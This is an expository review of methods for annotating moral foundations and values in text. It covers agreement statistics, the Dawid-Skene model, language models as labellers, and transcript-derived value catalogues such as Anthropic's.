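Researchers first applied the theory to text by counting words. The original Moral Foundations Dictionary contains 156 words and 168 word stems, according to *Morality-Based Assertion and Homophily on Social Media*. A program adds to a text's authority score each time the text contains "duty", for example. Graham and two co-authors used the dictionary to compare sermons from liberal and conservative churches, and found the same differences as in the surveys. *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon* reports that a second version has about 210 words per category, compared with about 32 in the first.

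For the extended version, people first labelled passages in news articles. The researchers then gave each of 3,270 words a probability for each foundation, which *Moral Association Graph* describes as the likelihood that the word appears where an article expresses that foundation. A word could now count partly towards several foundations.

Word counts still ignore context. In *EMONA*, Lei, Miah and colleagues (2024) point out that dictionaries label common words too readily and miss moral concerns expressed in words they don't list. They asked annotators to find events in news articles that the writer or a quoted source judged morally. A dictionary found these events with an F1 score of 0.32, compared with 0.64 for a language model trained on the annotators' labels.

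Researchers needed texts labelled by people to train and test such models. Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues published labelled tweets in *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, and a corpus of labelled Reddit comments followed. The third large collection is the set of news passages used to build the extended dictionary. All three contain human writing. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) finds that the three projects defined the foundations consistently, except that the Reddit coders labelled equality and proportionality separately rather than as fairness.

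The table gives the size of each corpus and the PABAK agreement scores that Skorski and Landowska report. PABAK is raw agreement on a different scale.

| | Reddit | Twitter | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 17,885 | 33,686 | 54,867 |
| Labellers | 6 trained coders | 23 trained annotators | 654 crowd workers |
| Annotations per text | 3.4 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| Care | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Fairness | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
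| Loyalty | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Authority | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Sanctity | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Any moral content | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.00 |

The score of 1.00 for the news corpus is meaningless because the corpus records only the foundations that workers marked. Every annotation therefore counts as moral, so there could be no disagreement about whether moral content was present.

Agreement was lowest in the news corpus for all five foundations. A PABAK of 0.33 for care means that two workers made the same choice about 67% of the time. The workers had less training than the Twitter and Reddit labellers, and news reports often imply a judgement without stating it. These figures cannot show which factor lowered agreement more.

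### Why sanctity scores 0.83 on Reddit

Sanctity has the highest score, so Reddit coders seem to agree on it more than on care, even though its meaning depends heavily on culture and religion. This is probably because they seldom used the label. Suppose that two coders each mark sanctity in 5% of comments, chosen at random. They will both mark 0.25% of the comments and both leave 90.25% unmarked, so they agree 90.5% of the time and their PABAK is 0.81. The actual score is barely higher. A rough calculation from Skorski and Landowska's estimated error rates suggests that the Reddit coders did mark sanctity in about 5% of comments.

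If the coders marked care at random in 20% of comments, they would score only 0.36, so the reported 0.67 for care may reflect far more real agreement than the 0.83 for sanctity. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) models each annotator separately and measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for how often people use each label. It finds lower agreement on the binding foundations than on care and fairness, the reverse of the Reddit ranking.

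In *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*, annotators labelled 50,961 samples of everyday speech, very few of which had moral content. PABAK, a measure of annotator agreement, was between 0.94 and 1.00 for each of the ten virtues and vices. Subversion scored 1.00, but so would a label that nobody applied. PABAK was lower, at 0.80, for whether a sample was moral at all, a label that annotators applied more often.

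This effect also lowers the score for "any moral content" relative to the others, because a text is more likely to express at least one foundation than to express any particular one. The scores of 0.34 on Twitter and 0.38 on Reddit therefore do not prove by themselves that deciding whether a text has moral content is the hardest decision. Lei and colleagues provide better evidence that it is harder than naming the kind of moral concern, since they report kappa. Their five annotators trained together over several rounds and then labelled the same 25 news articles. Average pairwise kappa was 0.53 on whether an event carried a moral judgement, but 0.72 on which of the ten virtues or vices applied to events identified as moral.

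Labellers of chatbot replies would often face the harder decision of whether a text has any moral content. A chatbot might tell a tenant to ask for their deposit back in writing and to keep a copy of the letter. One labeller could see fairness in this, since the tenant is claiming what the landlord owes them, while another could see only practical advice.

### Clean sentences and natural material

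Annotators agree more on text written to raise a moral issue. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement*, had three people label short, plain statements, such as "I crushed the frog", from a benchmark of everyday ethical situations. For each statement, they chose which of six foundations, including liberty, the act violated. Alpha averaged 0.705, just above Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions.

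For comparison, Condez, Tavares and Magalhães (2025) had twelve people label 200 photographs for *MoralCLIP*, with three people per image, and dropped one person whose answers hardly varied. Alpha was 0.42 for care, 0.40 for purity, 0.29 for loyalty, 0.22 for authority and 0.18 for fairness. A picture of a handshake can suggest cooperation or respect, and no words indicate which the photographer meant. The two studies differ in much more than how clearly the material raises a moral issue, so the gap between their results only suggests that this clarity affects agreement.

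A comparison within one project is more informative. *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024) contains posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, grouped by topic. Agreement, measured by kappa, was high for about half the topics and reached 0.92 for posts about protecting animals. The researchers suggest that these high-agreement topics are explicitly moral. Agreement was lower on the remaining topics, where posts were more general.

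Chatbot conversations cover cooking, code and holiday plans as well as moral dilemmas. If an evaluation uses only dilemmas, people will probably label the model's replies consistently, but they may be less consistent when labelling replies on other subjects.

### Estimating true labels from people who disagree

Skorski and Landowska studied how well language models label moral foundations compared with people. They needed a correct answer for each text, but the annotators often disagreed. Earlier studies had resolved such disagreements with simple rules. A strict majority rule drops texts without clear agreement, which leaves the easier ones. An inclusive rule counts a foundation as present if even one annotator marked it.

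They instead used a version of the Dawid–Skene model, a statistical method that estimates the true labels and each annotator's reliability at the same time. It treats each foundation as a separate yes-or-no question and estimates the share of texts in which the foundation is truly present, along with how often each annotator marks it when it is present and when it is absent. A program searches for the most probable values given everyone's annotations, starting from a weak assumption that people are right more often than wrong. Annotators who tend to agree with the others are rated as more reliable, and their answers count for more.

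For a single text, the probability of each possible truth is

P(truth is k) ∝ π(k) × θ₁(k) × θ₂(k) × …

Here k is the true label, either "present" or "absent", π(k) is the share of all texts whose true label is k, and each θ(k) is the probability that an annotator would give the answer they gave if the true label were k. The sign ∝ means that the two results must be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose that care is present in 10% of texts, and that each of three annotators finds half of the real cases and wrongly marks 10% of the other texts. If two annotators mark a text and the third does not, the value for "present" is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125, and the value for "absent" is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0081. Dividing 0.0125 by the sum of the two values gives a 61% probability that care is present. If only one annotator had marked the text, the probability would be 15%. The method keeps this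 uncertainty, which a majority vote would discard.

Skorski and Landowska then added one language model at a time as an extra annotator and repeated the estimation for each. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, models from 2024 and 2025 that newer systems have since overtaken. They scored each model by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of texts with a moral foundation that the model marked and the share of texts without it that the model left unmarked.

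The three models typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators. On average, they missed 19.4% of the cases where a foundation was present, compared with 52.7% for people. But they wrongly marked a foundation as present in 16.1% of the texts where it was absent, while people did so in 10.1%.

The ranking had exceptions. GPT-5 mini, which the researchers tested only on news, came near the middle of the crowd workers for authority, loyalty and sanctity. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick did worst at judging whether a Reddit comment had any moral content, which people also find hard. They scored 68% and 62% respectively, against an average of 75% for the coders. Both were at or near the bottom of a group that included only six people.

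### What "better than human" can mean here

The true labels can only be estimated from the annotators' answers, so a high score means that a model agrees with an estimated consensus, which gives more weight to annotators estimated to be more reliable. Individual annotators deviate from that consensus because of their own oversights and habits, so a model can score higher than the average annotator without detecting anything that the annotators as a group missed.

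The model under test also helps to form the consensus it is scored against. This matters most for the news corpus, which has only 1.3 human annotations per text. When a text has one annotator, the model's answer largely determines the consensus. If that annotator marks care, the probability that care is present is 36%, using the same rates as in the earlier example. Suppose a language model misses care in 20% of the texts that contain it and wrongly marks it in 16% of those that don't. If the model also marks care, the probability rises to 74%. If it does not, the probability falls to 12%.

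That may help explain why the three models' lead over people was largest on news, where it averaged about 19 percentage points across the five foundations, compared with about 11 on Twitter and Reddit. Another possible reason is that the crowd workers were less careful than the trained annotators. The Twitter and Reddit results are more convincing, because several people labelled most of those texts and the model had less influence on the outcome.

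The choice of rule also affects whether models or people seem to miss moral content, so the measured human error rate depends partly on the method. In an earlier study that used the inclusive rule, Skorski and Landowska found that language models marked fewer of the real cases than expected. When they estimated the truth with the Bayesian method, they found that people missed more than half of the real cases.

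Skorski and Landowska had an independent expert review posts in which the models had found much more moral content than people had, and the expert sided with the models in most cases. This supports their view that annotators overlook moral content. However, the sample contained only posts of this kind, so it cannot show how often people are right when they mark something that a model leaves out.

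Some of the extra labels are also debatable. One commenter criticised a therapist for telling a friend about a client. No annotator found moral language in the comment, which is hard to defend, since it calls the behaviour "immoral". But Claude marked all five foundations, including sanctity, because the comment "treats therapeutic confidentiality as sacred". The theory's founders trace sanctity to disgust and the avoidance of disease. A labeller who applies it to anything figuratively "sacred" will find it in any text about a firm rule.

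The difference in false alarm rates between models and people, which Skorski and Landowska call slight, has a large effect when a foundation is rare. If a foundation is present in 10% of texts, then at average error rates a model would mark it in about 23% of all texts and a person in about 14%. The person's total is closer to the true 10%, even though the person misses many more real cases.

Other comparisons are less favourable to the models. Lei and colleagues measured how well GPT-4, a model from 2023, agreed with each of their five annotators, without estimating a true label. Kappa for whether an event was moral was 0.47 between GPT-4 and the annotators, compared with 0.53 between the annotators themselves. For which of the ten virtues or vices the event involved, it was 0.55, compared with 0.72. Newer models may do better, and the annotators had trained together, an advantage no model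 had.

How well a model compares with people also depends on which people are chosen. For *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), three experts and two student assistants judged whether passages were moralising. The experts agreed most with each other, and the language models' labels were closer to the students' than to the experts'. If the same is true of moral foundations, a model could outrank a large pool of crowd workers and still differ from specialists in the ways that beginners do.

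Skorski and Landowska's results suggest that the three models are useful for finding passages that people have overlooked, but do not justify overruling a panel of trained annotators with a model's labels.

### Foundation labels on model-written text

The agreement scores so far come from human-produced tweets, comments, news, speech, test sentences and images. Studies of language models often use such material too. For example, *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) has five models rate the moral foundations in posts about personal conflicts and checks their ratings against people's.

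*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) comes closer to labelling a model's own moral reasoning. People and models judged the same items and then chose the moral principles behind their judgement from a list, so no one had to interpret free responses. The researchers could check whether a model that reached the same verdict as people also gave the same grounds. They used the majority verdict of three annotators for comparison but did not treat it as moral truth.

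Quan and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, explain in free text why each statement described something wrong and name the moral foundation that the act violated. The same model then translated its explanation into formal rules, and a logic program derived the violated foundation from those rules. For 166 easier statements, the program's result matched the model's label 40.4% of the time at first and 65.1% after three rounds of revising the explanations. For 145 harder statements, the match rate rose from 31.7% to 55.2%.

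These percentages measure whether an explanation logically supports its label, not how often two readers agree. The program counts an explanation as incomplete if it leaves out an obvious step that a reader would fill in, such as that crushing an animal hurts it. Even so, in more than half of the first explanations, the stated reasons did not lead to the foundation the model had named. This is a reason for caution about using a model's own account of its moral grounds as the label for its response.

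## Value catalogues built from model transcripts

A transcript-derived catalogue takes its value names from a model's replies, so it can include labels for behaviour that Schwartz's values and the moral foundations don't obviously cover, such as explaining a tax form clearly. Huang and colleagues at Anthropic published the first large catalogue of this kind in April 2025. They used Claude models to select the conversations, name the values and group the names, so the catalogue partly reflects how Claude describes its own replies.

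### From conversations to names

The process began with a random sample of 700,000 conversations from free and paid Claude accounts during one week of February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the replies in 91% of them.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, then rated each conversation on a four-level scale for how much subjective judgement the request required. A question about the capital of France is at the lowest level. Debugging a function is at the second, because there may be several ways to fix the code but it either works or it doesn't. Planning two weeks in Italy is at the third, and deciding whether to become a vegetarian is at the fourth. The researchers kept the upper two levels, which left 308,210 conversations, or 44% of the sample. Reviewers checked 90 of Haiku's ratings and found that it had correctly separated the upper two levels from the lower two in 97.8% of cases.

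All the frequencies Huang and colleagues report therefore describe conversations that called for judgement. A model that admits it doesn't know the answer to a factual question is arguably showing honesty, but the filter would probably have removed that conversation.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the remaining conversations and named the values in the assistant's messages. The prompt covered four situations: the assistant supports the user's values, shows values through its own choices and framing, raises considerations the user had not mentioned, or redirects a request. Claude had to name each value in one to four words, "as accurate and precise as possible", or write "none". It named an average of four values per conversation and answered "none" for 1.4%.

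Claude had no list to choose from, so it could describe the same consideration in different words each time, and being asked for precision encouraged it to make fine distinctions. The catalogue has separate entries for "patient autonomy", "learner autonomy" and "team autonomy". The researchers see this as a strength, because autonomy means something different in a hospital than in a classroom. But with labels this specific, two labellers who both notice a concern for autonomy may write down different values.

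The total of 3,307 also depends on a privacy rule. No one at Anthropic read the sampled conversations, and the system discarded any value name that occurred in only one or a few of them. In a larger sample, more names would probably have occurred often enough to be kept.

### Sorting the names into groups

A list of 3,307 value names is too long to use directly, so Huang and colleagues arranged it in a hierarchy. A program turned each name into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for phrases with similar meanings, and grouped names with similar embeddings into clusters. Claude 3.5 Haiku proposed broader categories for the clusters, merged categories that were too similar, assigned each name to a category and rewrote the category's title to fit its contents. The program then repeated these steps on the categories.

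The researchers decided in advance that the hierarchy would have four levels, including the original names, and five groups at the top. A formula set the target size of the levels in between by shrinking each level by the same factor:

factor = (top groups / original names)^(1 / (levels − 1))

For this catalogue, the factor is (5 / 3,307)^(1/3), or about 0.115, which gives targets of roughly 380 and 44 groups for the middle levels. The program produced 266 and 26, presumably because Haiku merged similar categories. The researchers chose five top groups for presentation and could have set the target to eight using the same procedure, so the number five is not a finding about Claude.

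They also reviewed every group by hand and rewrote the names and descriptions that seemed unclear, wordy or inaccurate. The table shows the resulting top groups, with each group's share of all the labels Claude assigned.

| Top group | Share of labels | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | Efficiency, quality and organisation |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | Sound reasoning and reliable knowledge |
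| Social | 21.4% | Relationships, community and respect |
| Protective | 13.9% | Safety, ethical treatment and preventing harm |
| Personal | 11.1% | Growth, self-expression and wellbeing |

These shares depend on where the category boundaries fall. For instance, "patient autonomy" could go under Personal, whose description mentions autonomy, or under Protective, whose description mentions care protocols. In a summary for general readers, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the process may have oversimplified some ambiguous values or put them in the wrong category.

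### A few common names and a long tail

Five value names are much more common than the rest. Claude labelled 23.4% of the subjective conversations with "helpfulness", 22.9% with "professionalism", 17.4% with "transparency", 16.6% with "clarity" and 14.3% with "thoroughness". The next most common, "efficiency", appeared in 6.6%. The top five make up nearly 24% of all labels, while the rarest three quarters of the names each occur in fewer than about 123 of the 308,210 conversations.

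A value's rank depends partly on how consistently Claude named it. Helpfulness has one obvious name, but concern for getting things right is split among "accuracy" (5.3%), "analytical rigor" (5.5%), "precision", "technical precision" and others. With a labeller who always used "accuracy" for this concern, "accuracy" would have ranked higher for the same replies.

"Helpfulness" is prominent partly because the catalogue counts the ordinary helpfulness expected of any assistant. The reviewers had trouble distinguishing this from cases in which Claude went further. Huang and colleagues considered leaving out the ordinary kind, but kept it because service values make up so much of what Claude expresses. A team studying what distinguishes Claude from other assistants could reasonably have excluded it, and its catalogue would have had a different top five.

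How often a value label appears also depends on what users ask for. In a separate sample of conversations with Claude 3 Opus, a larger and older model, "helpfulness" appeared in 10.5% of conversations, compared with 24.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People used Opus heavily for academic papers and creative writing. Among software development conversations alone, the order reversed, with "helpfulness" appearing in 17.5% for Opus and 9.0% in the main sample.

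Most of the information about context comes from the rare value names. The researchers compared how often each value appeared with each task to how often it would if the two were unrelated. They expressed the difference as a standardised score, with 4.33 as the threshold for significance. "Historical accuracy" scored 24.55 for the analysis of controversial historical events, and "healthy boundaries" was strongly associated with relationship advice. Some of this may be an effect of wording, because Claude models labelled both the task and the value from the same conversation, and a model labelling a conversation about history is more likely to produce "historical accuracy" than "accuracy".

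A few rare value names helped the researchers identify possible jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. "Dominance", "amorality" and "sexual exploitation" each appeared in less than 0.16% of conversations, and most names of this sort appeared in about 0.01%, or some 30 conversations. The researchers passed these cases to Anthropic's safety teams. It matters little here if another labeller would have written "cruelty" instead of "dominance", because the label only has to lead investigators to something worth checking.

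### Approving a label and assigning one

The main evidence that Claude's labels are accurate is that six reviewers approved them in 79 of 80 conversations (98.8%). These conversations came from feedback that users had submitted, not from the private main sample, and may differ from everyday ones.

The reviewers saw Claude's labels and the short reasoning behind them. Huang and colleagues told them to think of the values they would have named, and to check that Claude's labels covered these well and that the reasoning did not read too much or too little into the conversation. The researchers explain that they could not expect a person naming values freely to choose exactly the same words as the model. This is a fair reason not to require identical wording, but doing so also makes the test easy to pass.

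An invented example shows why. Two reviewers see five replies. For each reply, they write down their own label before deciding whether the model's label is acceptable.

| What the reply does | Model's label | Reviewer A's own label | Reviewer B's own label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests asking a manager for new duties | Personal agency | Personal agency | Initiative |
| Compares two rental contracts line by line | Thoroughness | Diligence | Thoroughness |
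| Tells a writer that the second chapter drags | Honesty | Constructive criticism | Candour |
| Advises waiting a day before answering an angry email | Emotional regulation | Patience | Prudence |
| Explains a tax form in plain words | Clarity | Clarity | Clarity |

Both reviewers would probably accept all five of the model's labels, an approval rate of 100%. But each reviewer chose the same label as the model only twice, and the two reviewers agreed with each other only once. Each reply has several defensible labels, so no one made a mistake. If every reply had eight defensible labels and each reviewer picked one at random, the reviewers would agree 12.5% of the time and still approve all of the model's labels.

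Approval shows that a label is defensible, but a value profile also depends on which of the defensible labels the labeller chose. If the labelling model tends to write "thoroughness" where most people would write "diligence", the profile will show thoroughness as common and diligence as rare. Grouping the names removes some of these differences, since "thoroughness" and "diligence" would probably end up together, but "patience" and "prudence" might stay separate.

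Another result from the same validation suggests that free naming raised the approval rate. The researchers also had Claude classify the assistant's response to the user's values as one of seven types, including strong support, mild support and reframing. Approval of these classifications was lower, at 90.0%, and reviewers had particular difficulty with degrees of support or resistance. When a question allows only one answer, a reviewer who would have chosen a different one has a clear reason to object.

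Even with a short list of values, readers can back a model's labels much more often than they agree with each other. In the study of Russian texts by Chetvergov and colleagues, at least one of two readers backed 95.0% of the models' labels, but the two readers agreed with each other on only 62.4% of the texts. Part of this gap arises because a label needed the backing of only one reader to count towards the first figure.

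*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) catalogues values from 5,728 dilemmas that people had posted in advice forums on Reddit, each with two options. OpenAI's GPT-4o named the main value behind each option. In one dilemma, it gave "fulfillment" for moving to a city and "stability" for staying in a small town. Two of the researchers reviewed 800 of these labels along with GPT-4o's justifications, and both approved 92% of them. Their kappa of 0.833 measures agreement on whether to approve a label. At this approval rate, it means they gave different verdicts on only about 17 of the 800 labels. It does not measure how often they would have written the same label themselves.

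For the other check, two of the researchers did work independently, each sorting 458 of the value names into the catalogue's four top groups. They agreed on 423 (kappa 0.896), and the automatic grouping matched theirs for 96.7% of those. This is good evidence that people can tell which group a name such as "perseverance in love" belongs to. The check didn't test the harder step of reading a text and deciding that it expresses perseverance in love rather than, say, loyalty or fear of change. Both researchers had also helped to develop the groups.

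### Would another team build the same catalogue?

The most common value names are fairly stable when the method stays the same. When Huang and colleagues applied it to a later sample of conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, eight of the ten most frequent values were the same as for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They do not report repeating the analysis with another company's model naming the values, so it is unclear how much of the list is due to Claude's vocabulary.

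The groups are less stable. The original hierarchy has 266 groups at its lowest level. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* sorted the same 3,307 names by hand into 339 values and reduced these to four axes. The two teams shared several members but grouped the list differently, each for its own purpose.

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) compares values numerically, aiming to group them by how a model treats them internally instead of by what their names mean. The researchers started with Anthropic's 266 groups and had a language model rewrite each one as a short definition of something an assistant does. For each definition, a model produced replies that followed the value and replies that went against it. The researchers recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes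 text, and subtracted the average for the opposing replies from the average for the supporting ones. The difference is a direction inside the model that represents the value.

The researchers' method, ValueMap, groups values with similar directions. They set the number of groups at four. Using Olmo-3.1-32B-SFT, an openly available model, they named the resulting groups attunement, rigor, stewardship and integrity. Attunement covers healthy relationships and emotional growth, and stewardship covers the long-term welfare of society. The researchers then repeated the process with a version of Qwen-3-8B, a smaller model from a different developer.

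To compare two groupings, Liu and colleagues used the adjusted Rand index. It looks at every possible pair of values, of which there are 35,245 for 266 values, and counts the pairs that both groupings put together. Like kappa, it then corrects for chance:

index = (P − E) / (M − E)

P is the number of pairs that both groupings put in the same group, and E is the number expected by chance for groups of those sizes. M is the highest number possible, taken as the average of the two groupings' counts of same-group pairs. Identical groupings score 1, and unrelated groupings score about 0.

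The two models' groupings scored 0.24 when compared with each other, and the Olmo grouping scored 0.10 when compared with Anthropic's five top groups. If two groupings each had four groups of equal size, and the values not in matching groups were spread evenly over the others, a score of 0.24 would mean that about 62% of the values were in matching groups, and 0.10 would mean about 49%. Chance alone would give 25%. These percentages are only a rough guide, because the real groups differ in size and Anthropic has five of them.

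For each model, the researchers made a table of how similar every value is to every other. The two tables had a correlation of 0.82, so they largely match on which values are close together and which are far apart, despite the low score between the models' groupings. Grouping loses much of this agreement because it forces each value into one category, while many values lie between groups and a small shift can move them from one to another. The values on Schwartz's circle also lack sharp boundaries.

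The score of 0.10 has a different explanation. Anthropic's procedure groups value names by similar meaning, while ValueMap groups values by similar effects inside a model. Neither grouping is a mistake, and a low score would be expected if meaning and internal effect often diverge.

Which grouping is more useful depends on the question. Liu and colleagues took 66 values from Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, trained models to follow one value at a time, and measured how the training changed their behaviour on the others. Similarity between two values' descriptions barely predicted these side effects (correlation 0.05), while similarity between their internal directions predicted them much better (0.45).

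They also tested whether each catalogue's groups bring together values with similar training effects. They scored each grouping by how many standard deviations it lies above the average random grouping. ValueMap scored 2.61 and Anthropic's groups scored 0.95. LitmusValues, which has a language model sort values into 16 categories based on theories of human values, scored 1.62. A high share of "epistemic" labels therefore summarises words with related meanings, but is weak evidence of a single disposition that training would strengthen or weaken as a whole.

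All these comparisons start from Anthropic's names for values or from values that Anthropic wrote down. A team that collected its own transcripts and had its own model name the values would have more chances to produce a different catalogue.

### Different material, different groups

Chen and colleagues applied Anthropic's grouping procedure to values from everyday dilemmas and got different top-level groups, which shows how much the source material matters. They sorted 2,288 value names into successive levels of 175, 33 and 4 groups. The top four are Exploration & Growth, Security & Stability, Achievement & Impact, and Benevolence & Connection. None of these is a practical or epistemic group, although those two groups account for more than half of the labels in Anthropic's catalogue. Their absence fits the source material, since people deciding whether to leave a job or a friendship rarely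 choose between values such as clarity and thoroughness.

The researchers chose the number four here too, and they note that the groups resemble Schwartz's four broad groups. GPT-4o named the categories and may well have been trained on text about Schwartz's theory, so the resemblance is not fully independent support for the theory.

For this catalogue, GPT-4o labelled the values in text from people's dilemmas. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash then chose one option in each dilemma without explaining why, and each choice counted for the value behind that option. Benevolence & Connection won least often for all three models. Reversing the order of the options changed about 7.5% of the choices, so position had little influence. But counting choices this way assumes that a model chose an option because of the value GPT-4o had attached to it. A model might favour moving to the city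 because the post describes better job prospects there, which concern security as much as fulfilment. The researchers acknowledge that an option can involve several values.

*Values in the Wild* and the dilemma study both group values by the similarity of their names, while *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) groups them by how models score on them. It adapts a psychological method that uses the words describing people to find the important differences between them. Language models first extract "perceptions" from value-laden text that other models generated, and identify the value behind each one. The researchers then filter the list, measure how strongly a range of models lean towards each value, and group values together when models that score high on one also tend to score high on the other.

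Schwartz's circle rests on similar evidence, except that his ratings came from people. Other researchers can test a structure built this way by checking whether the same values also rise and fall together in models outside the original set. However, its accuracy depends on the scores, which another language model assigns. If that model confuses two values, they will appear to be correlated.

### The missing test

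A catalogue that is hard to reproduce can still be useful, as long as labellers can apply it consistently. Schwartz's list would be worth using even if no other psychologist had arrived at the same ten values. An inter-rater test of Anthropic's catalogue would check for this consistency by having several labellers apply the finished list to the same replies.

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had language models debate who was at fault in moral conflicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled each response with up to five values from the second tier of Anthropic's hierarchy, which the study gives as 276 values. The researchers did not expect judges to agree perfectly on such a subjective task. They found the agreement sufficient to proceed, but sensibly confined their secondary analyses to aggregate patterns across all the debates. The study therefore does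 not show that the labels on individual responses are reliable. The researchers also caution that the list reflects the values of one family of models in the role of an assistant.

A fuller version of the test comes from software engineering, where researchers often sort bugs, error messages and discussions into categories. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?*, studied whether language models can create these categories. They collected eight taxonomies (hierarchies of categories) that experts had made by hand, then used two methods to generate new ones from the same material. Like Anthropic's method, CLIMB clusters embeddings and has language models name the clusters. TnT-LLM has a language model summarise the material and repeatedly revise a list of categories.

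Three language models then applied each taxonomy to the original material. Each model chose the most specific category that fitted an item and did not see the others' choices. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha at the most detailed level, with the range across the five models that generated the taxonomies.

| Origin of the taxonomy | Alpha |
|---|---|
| TnT-LLM | 0.567–0.647 |
| CLIMB | 0.489–0.586 |
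| Human experts | 0.585 |

All of these averages are below Krippendorff's lower threshold of 0.667. The generated taxonomies did about as well as those made by experts, so a model-made catalogue is not necessarily less reliable. However, the annotators were all language models, and Nakashima and colleagues note that human annotators might apply the categories differently.

Agreement usually fell as the categories became more specific. The largest taxonomy had four levels, with 69 categories at the bottom, and alpha for its TnT-LLM versions fell from 0.469 at the top level to 0.372 at the bottom. Agreement was also lower when annotators had to infer the category. It was around 0.7 to 0.8 for discussions whose topic was usually clear from the text, but about 0.35 to 0.5 for errors in code, where annotators had to work out what had gone wrong. Value labels are probably more like the code errors,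 since the values behind a reply are seldom explicit in its text.

Overlapping categories also caused disagreement. In one case, a program could not connect to a server, and the annotators split between two categories in the CLIMB taxonomy, "Network Dependency Failures" and "Remote Dependency Connection Flakiness". The expert taxonomy had one suitable category, "Timeout Issues", and all three annotators chose it. Across the study, taxonomies with less overlap tended to have higher agreement (a correlation of 0.31), whereas broader coverage of the subject made no measurable difference. Anthropic's catalogue has many near-synonyms, so it is likely to have the same problem.

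A taxonomy can look good and still be hard to apply. Language models rated taxonomies from TnT-LLM and from experts for clarity, structure, overlap and completeness, and gave the two almost identical scores on average. Readers may find the groups in Anthropic's hierarchy sensible too, but that does not show how consistently labellers would use them.

The software study is not a reliable guide to how well labellers would agree on values. Its annotators gave each item one label, usually from no more than a few dozen categories, while a labeller using Anthropic's catalogue would give each reply several labels from a list of 266 or 3,307. Both differences seem likely to make exact agreement harder, although overlapping sets of labels could count as partial agreement.

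The catalogue is also too large to test every value separately. Krippendorff's rule of at least five chance agreements per label requires about 92 conversations for "helpfulness" but about 31 million for a value that occurs in 0.04% of conversations, so no one can check three quarters of the names individually. Testing the groups is more practical. If Claude's four labels per conversation were spread evenly, the 266 groups would require about 22,000 conversations and the 26 groups about 210. Some groups are much rarer than average and would need more, but a few people could label several hundred replies with the 26 groups within weeks and report alpha for each group.

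## What each catalogue leaves out

Two labellers can agree almost perfectly even when their list of values omits most of what a model does, because both would label most replies "none". The resulting value profile would be consistent but nearly empty. A catalogue therefore needs a test of coverage as well as agreement.

### Measuring coverage

The simplest measure of coverage is how often labellers answer "none" when allowed to. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, collected 588 short morals written by people for story summaries in 14 languages, and 392 written by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the same stories. The same two models then judged whether each moral expressed each of Schwartz's ten values. The table shows how often they found none of the ten.

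| Who wrote the morals | GPT-4o as labeller | Gemini 2.5 Flash as labeller |
|---|---|---|
| People | 35.9% | 4.8% |
| Language models | 2.6% | 0.1% |

Schwartz's list fitted the model-written morals better than the human-written ones, whichever model did the labelling. Some of the human morals, such as "Fate always finds you", contain no goal to pursue, while the model-written ones often presented justice, truth or sacrifice as good.

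The choice of labeller also made a large difference. The two models gave the same answer to 85.3% of the individual yes-or-no questions, but GPT-4o left more than seven times as many human morals without a value. A moral is labelled "none" only if the answer is no for all ten values, so a small difference in strictness on each question can greatly change the number of unlabelled texts. If a labeller assigned each value independently to 10% of texts, about 35% of texts would have no label. At 26%, only 5% would.

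"None" can also mean either that the text expresses no value or that it expresses one the catalogue lacks. The annotators for *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) could tell these apart because, besides six foundations, they had a "thin morality" label for moral judgements that clearly refer to none of the six. The share of moral comments with only this label would directly measure the theory's coverage. Researchers can easily lose the distinction when they reuse the data. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* combines the corpus with two others and treats thin morality as the absence of every foundation, so a comment that condemns someone on unlisted grounds gets the same labels as a comment with no moral content.

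When labellers must choose a value, gaps in the catalogue lead to labels that fit poorly. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) reports that the crowd workers who labelled the ValueEval arguments were told to select one to five values for each, so even an argument that matched nothing on the list received a label. Researchers could measure how often this happens by asking labellers afterwards which labels they would withdraw if "none" were allowed.

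We can also compare two catalogues by counting the labels in one that have no counterpart in the other, but this requires a rule for what counts as a counterpart. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* uses embeddings, and treats a value as missing from a list if its similarity to the names there is below 0.53. By this rule, three of Schwartz's ten values (achievement, self-direction and hedonism) are missing from an earlier list of 745 values, which researchers had compiled by asking models to describe their own values.

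### One reply, three catalogues

WildChat is a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. In one of them, a user asks for proof that currency trading is haram, or forbidden, based on Islamic concepts and the recorded sayings of the Prophet Muhammad. The model replies that it should not take a position on a religious matter. It explains that some scholars forbid currency trading as speculation or gambling, while others permit it if traders avoid interest, uncertainty and deceit, and it recommends asking a qualified scholar. The user insists that currency trading is haram and asks for something trustworthy that a human could have written. The model gives much the same answer.

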